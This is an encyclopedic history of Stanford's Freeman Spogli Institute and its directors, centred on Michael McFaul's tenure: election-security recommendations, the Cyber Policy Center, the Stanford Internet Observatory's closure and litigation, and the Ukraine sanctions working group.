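# The Directors of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute and Michael McFaul's Tenure, 2015 to 2025

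## The institute and its directors, 1987 to 2014

The Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI) is Stanford University's main institute for research on world affairs. Its scholars study subjects including nuclear weapons, democracy, health policy and food supply. They also teach, and many have served in government. Research centers with their own leaders, staff and subjects do most of the institute's work, and the university appoints a director to head the whole. Eight people have held that post. Michael McFaul, a political scientist and former US ambassador to Russia, held it longest, from January 2015 to December 2025. What a director could do depended a good deal on how Stanford had set up the institute.

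### The founding

The Freeman Spogli Institute traces its origins to 1983, when Stanford appointed a faculty committee to review all of its international studies. The committee concluded that the university should be as much a leader in international studies as it already was in science and technology. It urged Stanford to create a single institute for the teaching, research, public service and administration of interdisciplinary international programs.

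In *Remembering Donald Kennedy*, Coit Blacker, a Russia specialist who became the institute's fourth director, recalled a less formal start. He wrote that Kennedy, then Stanford's president, drew him aside at an unrelated meeting in the mid-1980s and asked what the university should be doing in international studies. Kennedy appointed the committee several months later. The dates in the two accounts differ slightly, but in both, the university's leadership took the initiative. The committee recommended an "independent laboratory" under the dean of research, which meant the new body would not belong to any of Stanford's seven schools.

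Stanford created the Institute for International Studies in 1987. Some sources give 1988, including the Stanford News Service (1991) and the archival description in SNAC's *Stanford University. Institute for International Studies*. The most likely explanation is that Stanford decided to create the institute in 1987 but it didn't begin work until 1988. In December 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1987) reported that Richard Lyman, a former Stanford president, would return on September 1, 1988, as the institute's first director. The institute became the Stanford Institute for International Studies in 2003 and took its present name on September 1, 2005.

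Several of the institute's programs are older than the institute. The Stanford Program on International and Cross-Cultural Education, which writes teaching materials for schools, dates from 1976. John Lewis, a China scholar, and Sidney Drell, a physicist, founded what is now the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) in 1983. A forum on Northeast Asia followed soon after and grew into today's Asia-Pacific center. The centers are independent because the institute brought together programs that already had their own leaders, donors and habits.

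### What a director controls

The provost and the dean of research name the director after a committee searches for candidates. Senior fellows, who hold long-term faculty-level appointments at FSI, have sat on these committees, so the institute has some influence over the choice. Walter Falcon and Blacker both began with four-year terms, in 1991 and 2003, but Falcon stayed seven years and Blacker nine.

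The director shares power with the Faculty Committee, FSI's formal governing body. Its members represent the faculty of the centers and programs and meet regularly to deal with appointments and other business. A Steering Committee advises the director on management and growth, and an Advisory Board meets twice a year and helps find donors.

The centers have their own directors, and the head of FSI does not set their research agendas. Colin Kahl, who succeeded McFaul on January 1, 2026, discussed this arrangement with him a few weeks later in the institute's podcast conversation *The Value of Alliances Across Academia and Around the World*. Kahl called the centers "quasi-autonomous nation states" and said that trying to micromanage them would be "a fool's errand". McFaul agreed. Kahl saw the director's task as finding large questions on which several centers could work together.

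In fiscal year 2008-09 FSI took in about $28 million, 85 percent of it from its endowment, foundation grants and gifts, and 10 percent from the university's general fund. The proportions were similar in 2003, when the institute raised 85 percent of an $18 million budget itself, according to the Stanford News Service's *Coit D. Blacker named director of Stanford's Institute for International Studies*. An institute funded this way does not have to wait for money from the provost, but funders often restrict their grants and gifts to a specific purpose, often a particular center. In 2005, for instance, the real estate investor Walter Shorenstein endowed the Asia-Pacific center.

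A director's main means of influence are appointments, new centers, fundraising and convening. Appointments probably have the longest effect, since a senior fellow may stay for decades. A director cannot simply hire one, but can raise money to endow a position and so help decide which subjects get a permanent scholar. A director can also help start a center, turn a small program into one, or let one close. Both appointments and new centers depend on fundraising, and the director can use unrestricted money to support a new program until it finds its own funding. Convening, which costs the least, includes conferences, visiting speakers and joint projects between people who would otherwise work separately.

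The eight directors came to the post by different routes.

| Director | In office | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Lyman | September 1988 to August 1991 | President of Stanford, then of the Rockefeller Foundation |
| Walter Falcon | 1991 to August 1998 | Director of Stanford's Food Research Institute |
| David Holloway | 1998 to August 2003 | Co-director of CISAC |
| Coit Blacker | September 2003 to August 2012 | Deputy director of the institute and director of its democracy center |
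| Gerhard Casper | September 2012 to June 2013 | President of Stanford |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | July 2013 to January 2015 | Co-director of CISAC |
| Michael McFaul | January 2015 to December 2025 | Director of the democracy center, then US ambassador to Russia |
| Colin Kahl | Since January 2026 | Co-director of CISAC, with a senior Pentagon post in between |

Five of the eight directors had led or co-led one of FSI's centers. They seem likely to have respected the centers' independence, since they had enjoyed it themselves.

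### Lyman, Falcon and Holloway, 1988 to 2003

Lyman was a historian of the British Labour Party who had come to Stanford in 1958. According to Stanford University's *Richard W. Lyman, Stanford's seventh president, dead at 88* (2012), he served as provost and then president during the student protests over the Vietnam War, and left in 1980 to run the Rockefeller Foundation. He was about to reach the foundation's mandatory retirement age when Stanford brought him back. Few people could have had more standing with the deans and professors whose programs the new institute would bring together.

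Lyman's main work during his three years as director was bringing centers and programs into the institute. By 1991 it included the security center, the Northeast Asia forum, an Americas program and a research center in Kyoto, and it oversaw five teaching centers for regions of the world. Lyman also recruited an advisory council of current and former leaders from government, business and universities, chaired by former secretary of state George Shultz. The council first met in January 1991. The Online Archive of California's *Accession ARCH-1996-089 Richard W. Lyman Director's Records* lists tapes of sessions from that meeting on science and technology, the global environment, international security and the world economy.

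Falcon, who took over later that year, was an expert on agricultural policy whose career had centered on developing countries. He told the Stanford News Service that he wanted to "internationalize this university". In *Falcon to step down as IIS director*, Marisa Cigarroa reported that Provost Condoleezza Rice credited him with several achievements by the end of 1997. He had led the renovation of Encina Hall, which would put the institute and its programs under one roof. He had helped to establish an environmental forum, a program for scholars from Asia and the Pacific, and an initiative on global growth. He had also built links with the schools of medicine, earth sciences and engineering. The link with medicine led to a center for health policy, which the institute and the medical school created together in 1998.

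Holloway was the first director to come from inside the federation. Born in Ireland, he was a historian of Soviet nuclear policy and had helped run CISAC from 1991 to 1997. The lasting addition of his term was the Center on Democracy, Development, and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), which the institute launched in 2002 with Blacker, his deputy, as its first head. Blacker had also been acting director of the institute in 2000-01. Holloway described the institute as "a multidisciplinary community of scholars that works", a phrase Blacker borrowed when he succeeded him.

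### Blacker and the $50 million gift, 2003 to 2012

Blacker first came to Stanford in 1977 as a postdoctoral fellow in arms control. He later worked on Russia and Ukraine at President Clinton's National Security Council. James Sheehan, a historian on the 2003 search committee, said the committee wanted someone who could bring together all the institute's elements. Blacker said his first task would be to support the five existing centers "to become better at what they do".

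Two years later, Blacker had far more resources. On April 28, 2005, Stanford's president, John Hennessy, launched the International Initiative, a university-wide program on peace and security, better governance, and human well-being. Hennessy gave the institute the leading role, and Blacker became co-chair. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford Launches International Initiative with $94 Million in Gifts* reports that the largest gift, $50 million, came from Bradford Freeman and Ronald Spogli, two Stanford alumni who ran an investment firm together. The institute took their names that September. Susan Ford Dorsey paid to expand a master's program in international policy that the institute was to run jointly with the School of Humanities and Sciences.

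The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Annual Report 2005* (2005) describes what the $50 million would do for the director. The money endowed the directorship and gave the director discretionary funds to help centers "at critical junctures" and to carry promising programs through their early years. Together with money from the president's office, it created a $3 million fund for new research and teaching by teams from across the university. It also supplied base funding for up to ten professorships, for which Stanford would seek matching gifts. The provost, rather than the director, would hold the professorships and allocate them in consultation with the director and a faculty committee.

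*Power & Prosperity* (2007), the Freeman Spogli Institute's report for that year, shows Blacker using most of the means available to him as director at once, with McFaul by then his deputy. FSI was raising money to renovate the rest of the Encina complex and endow senior fellowships, and it was recruiting in education, biodefense, international history and development economics. It awarded a second round of seed grants, planned its third international conference, and took in two programs, one on global justice and one on conflict and negotiation. It also lost a center when the environmental scientists moved to Stanford's new Woods Institute for the Environment. Later in Blacker's tenure, FSI gained The Europe Center in 2010 and made the food security program a full center in 2011.

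When Blacker stepped down in 2012, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *With stories and praise, colleagues honor Blacker for leadership* credited his tenure with growth from four research centers to seven and from 21 professors to 32. The endowment had risen from $122 million in 2002 to nearly $200 million. The starting figure for the centers is doubtful, because the 2003 announcement of his appointment had counted five. The growth in faculty and endowment is harder to dispute, but it is unclear how much of it to credit to Blacker. Spogli told the farewell reception that Blacker was the most important reason for the gift, but donors tend to be generous with praise at such events, and the Initiative was Hennessy's. In Stanford Magazine's *Thinking Globally*, Blacker recalled that Provost John Etchemendy had been "very clear" about its goals from the start. The largest change in FSI's first quarter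 century therefore depended on the simultaneous support of the president, the provost, two donors and the director.

### Casper and Cuéllar, 2012 to 2015

Gerhard Casper, another former Stanford president, agreed to lead FSI for a single year and chaired the search for the next director. In February 2013 the university announced its choice, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a Stanford law professor who had worked in the Treasury under Clinton and on justice and immigration policy in the Obama White House. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford law professor, security expert to lead FSI*, he wanted to strengthen the centers, contribute more to graduate education, and start new work that cut across existing programs.

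Cuéllar directed the institute for about a year and a half before he left for the California Supreme Court. In a farewell interview on the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Governance* page, he put faculty hiring first among his achievements. FSI had hired six new faculty members, in fields from drug policy to nuclear security. He had also started an International Policy Implementation Lab, in which professors and students worked on practical problems such as air pollution in Bangladesh and rural schooling in China. FSI and the business school had begun a joint research program on global poverty. Most of this work involved bringing people together, which Cuéllar did well. While still at CISAC, he had answered a United Nations request for help with refugee settlements by recruiting, among others, the architects of Stanford's new concert hall.

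### Technology before 2015

FSI studied technology well before McFaul took over, but it mostly asked different questions then. The fullest account is in the institute's 2010 annual report, *The New Global Agenda*. In April of that year, FSI held a conference on technology, governance and global development to consider whether technology could improve the lives of the world's poor. Speakers discussed mobile phones that let nurses monitor patients remotely or farmers check the price of maize, and a cheap portable incubator for underweight babies. Bill Gates gave the closing lecture. FSI, under Blacker, then created a fund for projects to combat underdevelopment.

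CDDRL started a Program on Liberation Technology, led by the political scientist Larry Diamond, the philosopher Joshua Cohen and the computer scientist Terry Winograd. It ran a weekly seminar on how people used digital tools to defend rights and improve government, and a course in which students designed phone services for a Nairobi slum. In October 2010 it held a two-day conference on how citizens of authoritarian states used the internet to widen political freedom, and how the regimes censored it and used it for their own purposes.

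FSI's work on cybersecurity also began at one of its centers. CISAC started a project on it while Cuéllar was co-director, between 2011 and 2013. When Stanford Magazine's *The Borderless View of Tino Cuellar* (2013) asked about his research priorities, he listed immigration, public health, education and unconventional security threats, with cybersecurity and transnational crime as examples of the last. As FSI's director, he helped found the Stanford Cyber Initiative in late 2014. The Hewlett Foundation funded it with $15 million and gave the same amount each to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley. Stanford's grant was more than half of what FSI had taken in during 2008-09, but it went to a university-wide program in which FSI was a partner with the law and engineering schools. FSI also ran a cyber "boot camp" for congressional staff with the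 Hoover Institution, a separate Stanford policy institution.

None of FSI's six major research centers at the time focused on digital technology or on China alone. The institute did address rivalry between great powers. Blacker's 2007 report opened with the rise of China and India and Russia's use of its oil, and a conference in June 2010 covered conflicting interests between the United States and China. But the institute gave at least as much attention to cooperation. Blacker's first institutional priority in 2010 was a Stanford center at Peking University to promote a two-way exchange of people and ideas, and that June the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, came to campus to talk about innovation, investment and trade.

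In his farewell interview in December 2014, Cuéllar said FSI's "key breakthrough" had been to grow from its roots in geopolitics and security toward problems that all countries share. He named four at the core of its work: security, governance, international development and health. He described this shift away from rivalry nine months after Russia annexed Crimea. His successor, Michael McFaul, had been the American ambassador in Moscow until February 2014.

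## McFaul's first years as director, 2015 to 2019

McFaul had spent most of his adult life moving between Stanford, Moscow and Washington. He arrived at Stanford from Montana in 1981, aged 17, and first studied in Russia two years later. According to McFaul's *Vita* (2026), he was at Moscow State University in 1990-91, shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed. He worked in Moscow again in 1992 for the National Democratic Institute, an American organization that supports parties and elections abroad. In the mid-1990s he hosted a news program on Russian television and joined Stanford's political science department. His books covered Russian elections and parties, American policy toward Russia, and how democracies can support democratic change abroad.

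He had also helped lead FSI before becoming its director. As director of CDDRL from 2005 to 2009, he started an honors program for undergraduates and a summer fellowship for lawyers, politicians and activists trying to strengthen democratic institutions in their own countries. He was also FSI's deputy director from 2006 to 2009 and its acting director in 2007-08.

In January 2009 McFaul became President Obama's adviser on Russia at the White House, and in 2012 he became ambassador in Moscow. His mandate was to "reset" relations. CDDRL's *McFaul returns to Stanford* credits him with helping Russia into the World Trade Organization, easing visa rules and negotiating the removal of Syria's chemical weapons. But relations worsened while he was in Moscow, as Russia banned Americans from adopting Russian children and took in Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence secrets. McFaul,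 who had never sent a tweet before he became ambassador, used Twitter to reach Russians directly and had more than 60,000 followers when he left.

Stanford announced McFaul's appointment as director in November 2014, the day after California's voters approved Cuéllar for the state's supreme court. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Former ambassador, political scientist McFaul to lead FSI*, he said he wanted to use his government experience to increase FSI's influence on policy debates "in Washington and around the world" and to work more closely with the Hoover Institution, where he was also a senior fellow. Neither aim required the centers to change their research. McFaul pursued the first partly as an analyst for NBC News throughout his directorship and as a Washington Post columnist from 2015 to 2024.

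### Russia and the 2016 election

The Russian government's interference in the 2016 US presidential election connected McFaul's subject with technology. In *Securing American Elections*, McFaul, Kass and colleagues (2019) traced the interference to President Vladimir Putin's belief that the United States wanted to weaken Russia and undermine his rule. Putin also had a grievance against Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate. As secretary of state, she had criticized Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, and he accused her of encouraging the protests that followed. McFaul took up his post in Moscow soon afterward.

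Russian agents stole emails from Clinton's party and her campaign chairman and had them published. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran social media accounts that posed as American activists, and tens of millions of people saw their posts. Russian military intelligence also broke into the Illinois election board's voter registration database and took data on thousands of voters. There was no evidence that anyone had changed a vote. McFaul and his co-author Bronte Kass judged that Russia had played only a marginal role in the result, which nobody could measure precisely. But they pointed out that the election was decided by 78,000 votes in three states.

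McFaul had studied Putin long enough to explain his motives, but he needed colleagues who understood the methods. In a 2017 interview he said that many traditional security experts knew little about computer science, "including me". His paper *Putinism and the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, published in March 2019, used "Putinism" for an ideology that sets conservative, Christian and national values against what Putin sees as a decadent liberal West. From 2016 to 2020 McFaul also held a Hewlett Foundation grant with the political scientists Francis Fukuyama and Anna Grzymala-Busse for Global Populisms, a project that produced a report in March 2020.

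### The Stanford Cyber Initiative

McFaul could find those colleagues through the university-wide Stanford Cyber Initiative, in which FSI already had a share. George Triantis, a law professor, had led the initiative since its launch in 2014. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Cyber Initiative tackles Internet technology concerns* lists its broad original themes as trustworthiness, governance and the unexpected effects of new technology. McFaul became a co-director of the initiative in 2016.

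By September 2017 the Stanford Cyber Initiative had moved into FSI, and McFaul was running it with Dan Boneh, a cryptographer in the engineering school. In Stanford News' *Stanford Cyber Initiative tackles pressing issues in cybersecurity* (2017), McFaul said they would fund fewer subjects and give each more money. The main three were cybersecurity, governance and the future of work. Every project needed an applied or policy component, and Boneh said that each crossed boundaries between Stanford's schools.

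The initiative supported researchers linked to CDDRL who were studying foreign governments' role in the 2016 election and how the law could restrict foreign interference without limiting free speech. Other scholars studied whether artificial intelligence would put people out of work. New courses covered fake news, privacy and "Facebook's foreign policy".

McFaul admitted that the field was still hard to define. He said he could name the top five journals in political science but doubted he could do the same for cyber policy. This was a practical problem for a university because young scholars build their careers by publishing in recognized journals. But the new field had an advantage for McFaul as director, since none of FSI's major centers yet claimed it as its main subject. The initiative also gave him a say over research money he hadn't had to raise himself.

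### *Securing American Elections*

The best-known product of this work in McFaul's first five years was *Securing American Elections*, which he edited and FSI published on June 6, 2019. Its 14 authors included computer security experts, lawyers, political scientists and former diplomats. The Justice Department's special counsel, Robert Mueller, had already reported on what Russia did, but his mandate did not include recommending how to prevent a recurrence. McFaul wanted a partial substitute for a commission like the one that investigated the September 11, 2001, attacks. He and his colleagues made 45 recommendations, some of which built on measures governments or companies had already taken.

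| Area | Main proposals | Already in place by June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting systems | Paper records of all votes, audits, test attacks, regular funding | Federal status as critical infrastructure since 2017; paper records in most states |
| Online political advertising | A clear ban on foreign purchases; wider disclosure | Public archives of political ads at Facebook, Google and Twitter |
| Foreign state media | Labels on material from registered foreign agents | Registration of the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik; some labels on YouTube |
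| Disinformation | Less precise ad targeting; a body through which companies share warnings | Company teams that found and closed fake accounts |
| Campaigns' foreign ties | Registration of foreign consultants; publication of candidates' tax returns and foreign contacts | A Senate bill on reporting foreign contacts |
| International rules | A coalition of democracies; a senior US official for the subject | G20 support for a rule against attacks on critical infrastructure |
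| Deterrence | Penalties announced in advance; continuous disruption of attackers | US sanctions; a reported cyber operation during the 2018 elections |

McFaul's first priority was a paper record of each vote, which voters could check before casting their ballots and officials could later compare with the machine's count. He and his colleagues also wanted every election to have a risk-limiting audit, in which officials hand-check enough ballots to make it unlikely that a wrong result would stand. Fourteen states still had polling places without such paper records in November 2018, though they expected few to use paperless machines in 2020.

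The advertising proposals were harder to design because most of the Russian advertisements had not mentioned a candidate. They addressed divisive subjects such as immigration and gun rights, which the disclosure rules did not cover. The Honest Ads Act, a Senate bill, would have extended disclosure to advertisements on "issues of national legislative importance", but left internet companies to decide what those were. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor, and Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, wanted the Federal Election Commission to decide instead.

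The authors mostly preferred disclosing foreign involvement to prohibiting it. They opposed banning RT because a ban would raise constitutional questions and invite retaliation against American media. Stanford News' *Ahead of the 2020 election, Stanford experts urge a concerted, national response* (2019) lists a ban on foreign campaign consultants among the proposals, but the authors asked only that consultants register and that candidates disclose using them.

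They also had to answer an objection to McFaul's earlier work, that the United States had little right to complain of interference after spending decades promoting democracy in other countries. They replied that democracy promotion helps an election reflect the will of the people, whereas interference distorts it. They proposed that foreign help with elections should be open, honest and meant to support the people's right to choose. Russia's fake accounts would fail those tests, but governments will often disagree about each other's intentions.

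Persily and Stamos took the proposals to policymakers in Washington within days, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Talking Election Security in the Nation's Capital*. MIT Technology Review's *US elections are still far too vulnerable to attack* (2019) found the proposals sensible but warned that foreign hackers and trolls would remain active even if the government adopted them.

Only some of the changes proposed at Stanford were later made. Congress did not pass the Honest Ads Act before the 2020 election, but some companies did limit the targeting of political advertisements. In late 2019 Twitter stopped accepting most political advertising, and Google announced that advertisers could target election ads only by age, gender and postal code. Both companies were under pressure from many sources, so it is unclear whether the Stanford proposals influenced them.

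The report clearly served McFaul's first aim, influencing policy debates, but did less for his second. The Hoover Institution publicized the report and described McFaul as one of its own senior fellows, though the two institutions' cyber boot camp predated his directorship.

### The Cyber Policy Center

On the day the report came out, FSI launched the Cyber Policy Center, with Boneh and Persily as co-directors. McFaul's role in the Cyber Initiative ended that year, and the new center seems to have largely replaced the initiative. This gave the institute a permanent center for the study of digital technology.

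The center opened with four programs, which Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (2021) describes:

- The Stanford Internet Observatory, under Stamos, studied the abuse of social media and other information technologies.
- The Program on Democracy and the Internet, under Persily, Fukuyama and the political theorist Rob Reich, looked for ways to make digital technology support democracy.
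- The Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, under Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, studied global competition in technology. It was also home to DigiChina, a project on Chinese digital policy.
- The Global Digital Policy Incubator, under the former diplomat Eileen Donahoe and Larry Diamond, worked on rules to protect human rights online.

Diamond had helped lead CDDRL's Program on Liberation Technology a decade earlier, when FSI's scholars were more hopeful about what the internet could do for people in authoritarian states. The new center's founders still spoke of the internet's benefits, but they focused on cybersecurity, disinformation and threats to elections. They planned to combine research with teaching and advice to governments and companies.

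The Stanford Cyber Policy Center announced its first executive director in *Kelly Born to Join Cyber Policy Center as Executive Director*. Born, a graduate of Stanford's international policy master's program, came from the Hewlett Foundation, which had also funded the Cyber Initiative and Global Populisms. By 2021 the center had added programs on platform regulation and the psychology of social media, and it listed 14 supporters, including the Defense Department and the Ford and Charles Koch foundations. The center later became a joint initiative of FSI and Stanford Law School.

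The Stanford Cyber Policy Center operated under that name from June 2019 to September 2025, according to an archive notice from the center, and its work "now continues with a broader scope" as the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center. In 2026, Stanford University's *Tech Impact and Policy Center* described the center's mission as advancing "human agency and well-being" in an era of social media and AI. By the time FSI's leadership changed, the institute was describing the geopolitics program, once part of the Cyber Policy Center's work, as part of CISAC.

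### The master's degree and Colin Kahl

McFaul also directed the master's program in international policy from 2017 to 2019. In 2018 it became the Ford Dorsey Master's in International Policy (MIP), a degree housed at FSI, with a new emphasis on changing policy as well as analyzing it. Second-year students now work in teams for two quarters on a problem for an outside organization, such as the State Department. A three-course sequence on the Middle East was planned for 2018-19, according to HSToday.

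The main addition in technology was a specialization in cyber policy, which McFaul expected to be among the first in the country. In 2017 he said its content was still "a pretty contentious issue". The specialization now requires two set courses and at least three electives, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Cyber Policy and Security*. FSI plans to replace it with a track in AI, cyber and technology policy for students who enter from autumn 2027. Fukuyama took over the degree in 2019. The program has remained small. Its largest class so far, the class of 2028, has 33 students, according to FSI's *Masters in International Policy*.

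McFaul's most important appointment in these years was probably Colin Kahl, a political scientist who had been national security adviser to Vice President Joe Biden and who later succeeded McFaul as director. Kahl became the first Steven C. Házy Senior Fellow in January 2018 and planned to study how emerging technologies affected nuclear rivalry. McFaul called him "that rare professor who truly bridges the gap between theory and policy". Stanford's provost had described McFaul in similar terms in 2014.

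The money for the position, however, came through one of the centers, CISAC. According to CISAC, Christine and Steven F. Hazy endowed the position because Scott Sagan, a professor at the center, had mentored their son when he was a student there. Kahl became CISAC's co-director later in 2018.

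## China, defense technology and the war in Ukraine, 2020 to 2025

### Two new centers

After 2019, FSI added two more centers, both concerned in part with great power competition. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI) studies the Chinese economy. The Gordian Knot Center for National Security Innovation brings students and technologists together to work on defense problems.

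SCCEI is a joint venture of FSI and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The economists Scott Rozelle and Hongbin Li lead it. Rozelle had spent decades surveying schools, health and incomes in rural China, and Li studied education and the labor market. The center's researchers mostly analyze large data sets, and they publish short briefs that explain academic findings to people outside economics.

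McFaul wrote in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) that the center's first conference, in spring 2024, dealt with technological competition between the United States and China. The Asia-Pacific center started a Taiwan Program the same year. As more of its scholars studied the rivalry, FSI was also rebuilding its ties with China, and it resumed student visits to Stanford's center at Peking University, which had stopped during the pandemic.

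McFaul was more directly involved in the Gordian Knot Center. He lists himself as its principal investigator, the scholar formally responsible for a research project, from 2020 to 2026. Its founders were Joe Felter, a former Pentagon official, Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, and Raj Shah, who had run the Pentagon's technology office in Silicon Valley. The Office of Naval Research provided early funding. One of the center's courses, Technology, Innovation and Great Power Competition, covers the rivalry with China and Russia. In another, Hacking for Defense, student teams work on a problem from a military or intelligence agency and interview about 100 people over ten weeks to learn what the agency really needs.

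A team in the first Hacking for Defense class, in 2016, worked on small radar satellites, which can produce images at night and through cloud. Its project grew into the company Capella Space. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, researchers in California used a Capella image to identify a Russian armored unit near the border. The course and the company predated the Gordian Knot Center, and Rozelle's research on rural China predated SCCEI. In both cases FSI built a center around people and work that Stanford already had, which is probably the easiest way for a director to add one.

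### The Stanford Internet Observatory

In 2024 FSI lost much of the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of its best-known programs. Alex Stamos had started it in June 2019 as part of the new Cyber Policy Center. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles nonprofit groups, the Hewlett Foundation paid for the launch, and the National Science Foundation provided $748,437 in 2021. The Observatory's researchers studied covert propaganda campaigns, false claims about vaccines, and the exploitation of children on Instagram. They also investigated child sexual abuse material in data used to train AI. *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, published by Tech Policy Press, called that investigation groundbreaking.

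Most of the controversy concerned the Election Integrity Partnership, which the Observatory ran with the University of Washington during the 2020 and 2022 elections. Renée DiResta, who managed the Observatory's research, described the partnership's methods in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026). In 2020 analysts, most of them undergraduates, looked for viral rumors about voting procedures and for attempts to discredit the election in advance. They logged each rumor as a "ticket" in project-management software. The partnership accepted tips from outsiders and invited both the Democratic and Republican national committees to send them.

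When a post seemed to significantly violate a platform's election rules, the analysts sometimes sent the ticket to that platform. According to DiResta, the platforms took no action about two-thirds of the time and otherwise mostly added labels. A smaller effort, the Virality Project, tracked rumors about COVID-19 vaccines.

Critics believed that the government was using universities to suppress speech it could not lawfully suppress itself. In May 2023 Jill Hines, a health activist in Louisiana, and Jim Hoft, the founder of the website The Gateway Pundit, sued Stanford, Stamos, DiResta and several others. America First Legal, a group run by the former Trump adviser Stephen Miller, represented them. Hines and Hoft called the research "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history". Missouri and Louisiana had made similar claims in a suit against the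 Biden administration, and that suit at first named the Observatory too.

Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed documents from Stanford and other universities. The committee also sought students' records and published some of their names, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. Critics claimed that the partnership had censored 22 million tweets. DiResta replied that the number came from a post-election count of all tweets about the most viral rumors.

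Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023. In June 2024 Platformer reported that Stanford had not renewed DiResta's contract, that others on the eight-person team had to look for new jobs, and that the Observatory would no longer research elections. Jeff Hancock, a communication professor who was already the Observatory's faculty director, took over its remaining work, which included work on child safety, an academic journal and an annual conference.

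The Stanford Internet Observatory publicly denied that Stanford had dismantled it because of outside pressure. It said its founding grants would soon run out and that it was looking for new funding. It also said some of its staff would study the psychology of misinformation around the 2024 election.

DiResta disagreed. She wrote that she had lost her job because of the attacks, and that lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure had together led Stanford to close the Observatory. She was grateful that the university had spent millions of dollars on the case but thought it had been unwilling to defend the research in public.

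The critics mostly treated the news as a victory. Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024) reported that Jordan wrote "Free speech wins again!" America First Legal's *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory, Atlantic Council* said the shutdown came "amid" the group's own lawsuit and Jordan's investigation. But the journalist Matt Taibbi, who had helped spread the censorship allegations, asked in *A Rare Win for Free Speech?* (2024) whether the win was illusory.

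These accounts can be reconciled. In 2024 the Observatory kept its name, journal and conference but lost its election project and most of its leadership. The shortage of money also cannot be separated from the political pressure. The Washington Post reported at the time that the Observatory was struggling to raise funds in an increasingly hostile climate.

Judge Terry Doughty, who had ruled for the critics in the states' case three years earlier, dismissed the lawsuit on July 1, 2026. Hines appealed and lost on November 24, as DiResta reported in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026). The appeals court found no communication between the partnership and Facebook about Hines. The Democratic National Committee had sent the partnership more than 200 pages and posts, including one of Hines's posts, which the partnership marked in its records as outside the project's scope.

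Some facts supported the critics. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* quotes passages of Doughty's ruling in which he noted that the researchers had recommended removing some of Hoft's posts. Platforms sometimes acted on the tickets and sometimes replied that a post broke no rules. Doughty found no evidence of coercion, and he dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing and the court lacked jurisdiction. He therefore did not settle whether university researchers should make such recommendations.

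McFaul's part in the decisions of 2024 is unclear, since neither the Observatory's statement nor DiResta's account mentions him. A director of FSI had limited means of protecting the program, because Stanford was a defendant and the Observatory depended on outside grants. McFaul might have been able to pay a small team for a year or two from discretionary funds, but that would not have stopped the subpoenas, and a public fight could have put other centers' funding at risk.

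Job security also mattered. Hancock was a Stanford professor and had become a senior fellow at FSI when he was named co-director of the Cyber Policy Center, an appointment McFaul welcomed in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Jeff Hancock Named Co-Director of the Cyber Policy Center*. DiResta was on a contract that Stanford could let expire. After the cuts, the Observatory's remaining work followed Hancock's research interests. A director who wants a subject to survive a political attack would therefore do well to have a senior fellow working on it beforehand.

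### The war in Ukraine and the sanctions group

FSI had strong connections in Ukraine before the full-scale invasion, largely because CDDRL had trained Ukrainian politicians and activists for years. One of them, Oleksandra Matviichuk, founded the Center for Civil Liberties, which shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2022. Another, Serhiy Leshchenko, attended CDDRL's summer fellowship and became an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky's chief of staff.

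That chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, set up the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions with McFaul in the spring of 2022, and McFaul has coordinated it since. Its members include economists, sanctions specialists and former officials from Ukraine, the United States and Europe, several of them at the Kyiv School of Economics.

By the end of 2024, the group had published 21 papers, which proposed measures against Russia's energy exports, its banks, and the officials and business figures who support the war. The group also tried to stop Russia from obtaining foreign parts for its weapons. Ukrainian investigators kept finding Western microchips in Russian missiles and drones, and the chips had often passed through other countries. The group urged governments to make manufacturers take more responsibility for where their products ended up.

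The group repeatedly proposed lowering the price cap on Russian oil. Under the cap, Western companies may ship or insure the oil only if the buyer pays no more than a set price. It is meant to cut Russia's income while keeping its oil on the world market. The G7 countries and their allies set the cap at $60 a barrel in December 2022, and the group wanted it much lower. The European Union and Britain reduced it to $47.60 in September 2025. Ukraine and several European governments had also asked for a reduction, so the group's share of the credit cannot be determined.

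In the institute's 2024 report, McFaul described the group's aims as ending the invasion and restoring Ukraine's territorial integrity. "New Sanctions to Pressure Russia to Agree to a Ceasefire in Ukraine", the group's 23rd paper, published in September 2025, had a more modest aim (McFaul, *2025 Year in Review*, 2025). The group gave McFaul an inexpensive way to influence policy as director, since it needed neither a new center nor a professorship. However, it depended heavily on his contacts, and another director could not easily have started it.

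### *Autocrats vs. Democrats*

McFaul published *Autocrats vs. Democrats* in October 2025, in his last months as director. He had begun work on it about a decade earlier, after a summer of research in Beijing. In *My Interview with The Wire China* (2026), he said that he was not a China expert but knew Russia and the Cold War well, and that he needed to learn about China to judge whether a new cold war had begun. His answer to that question was both yes and no.

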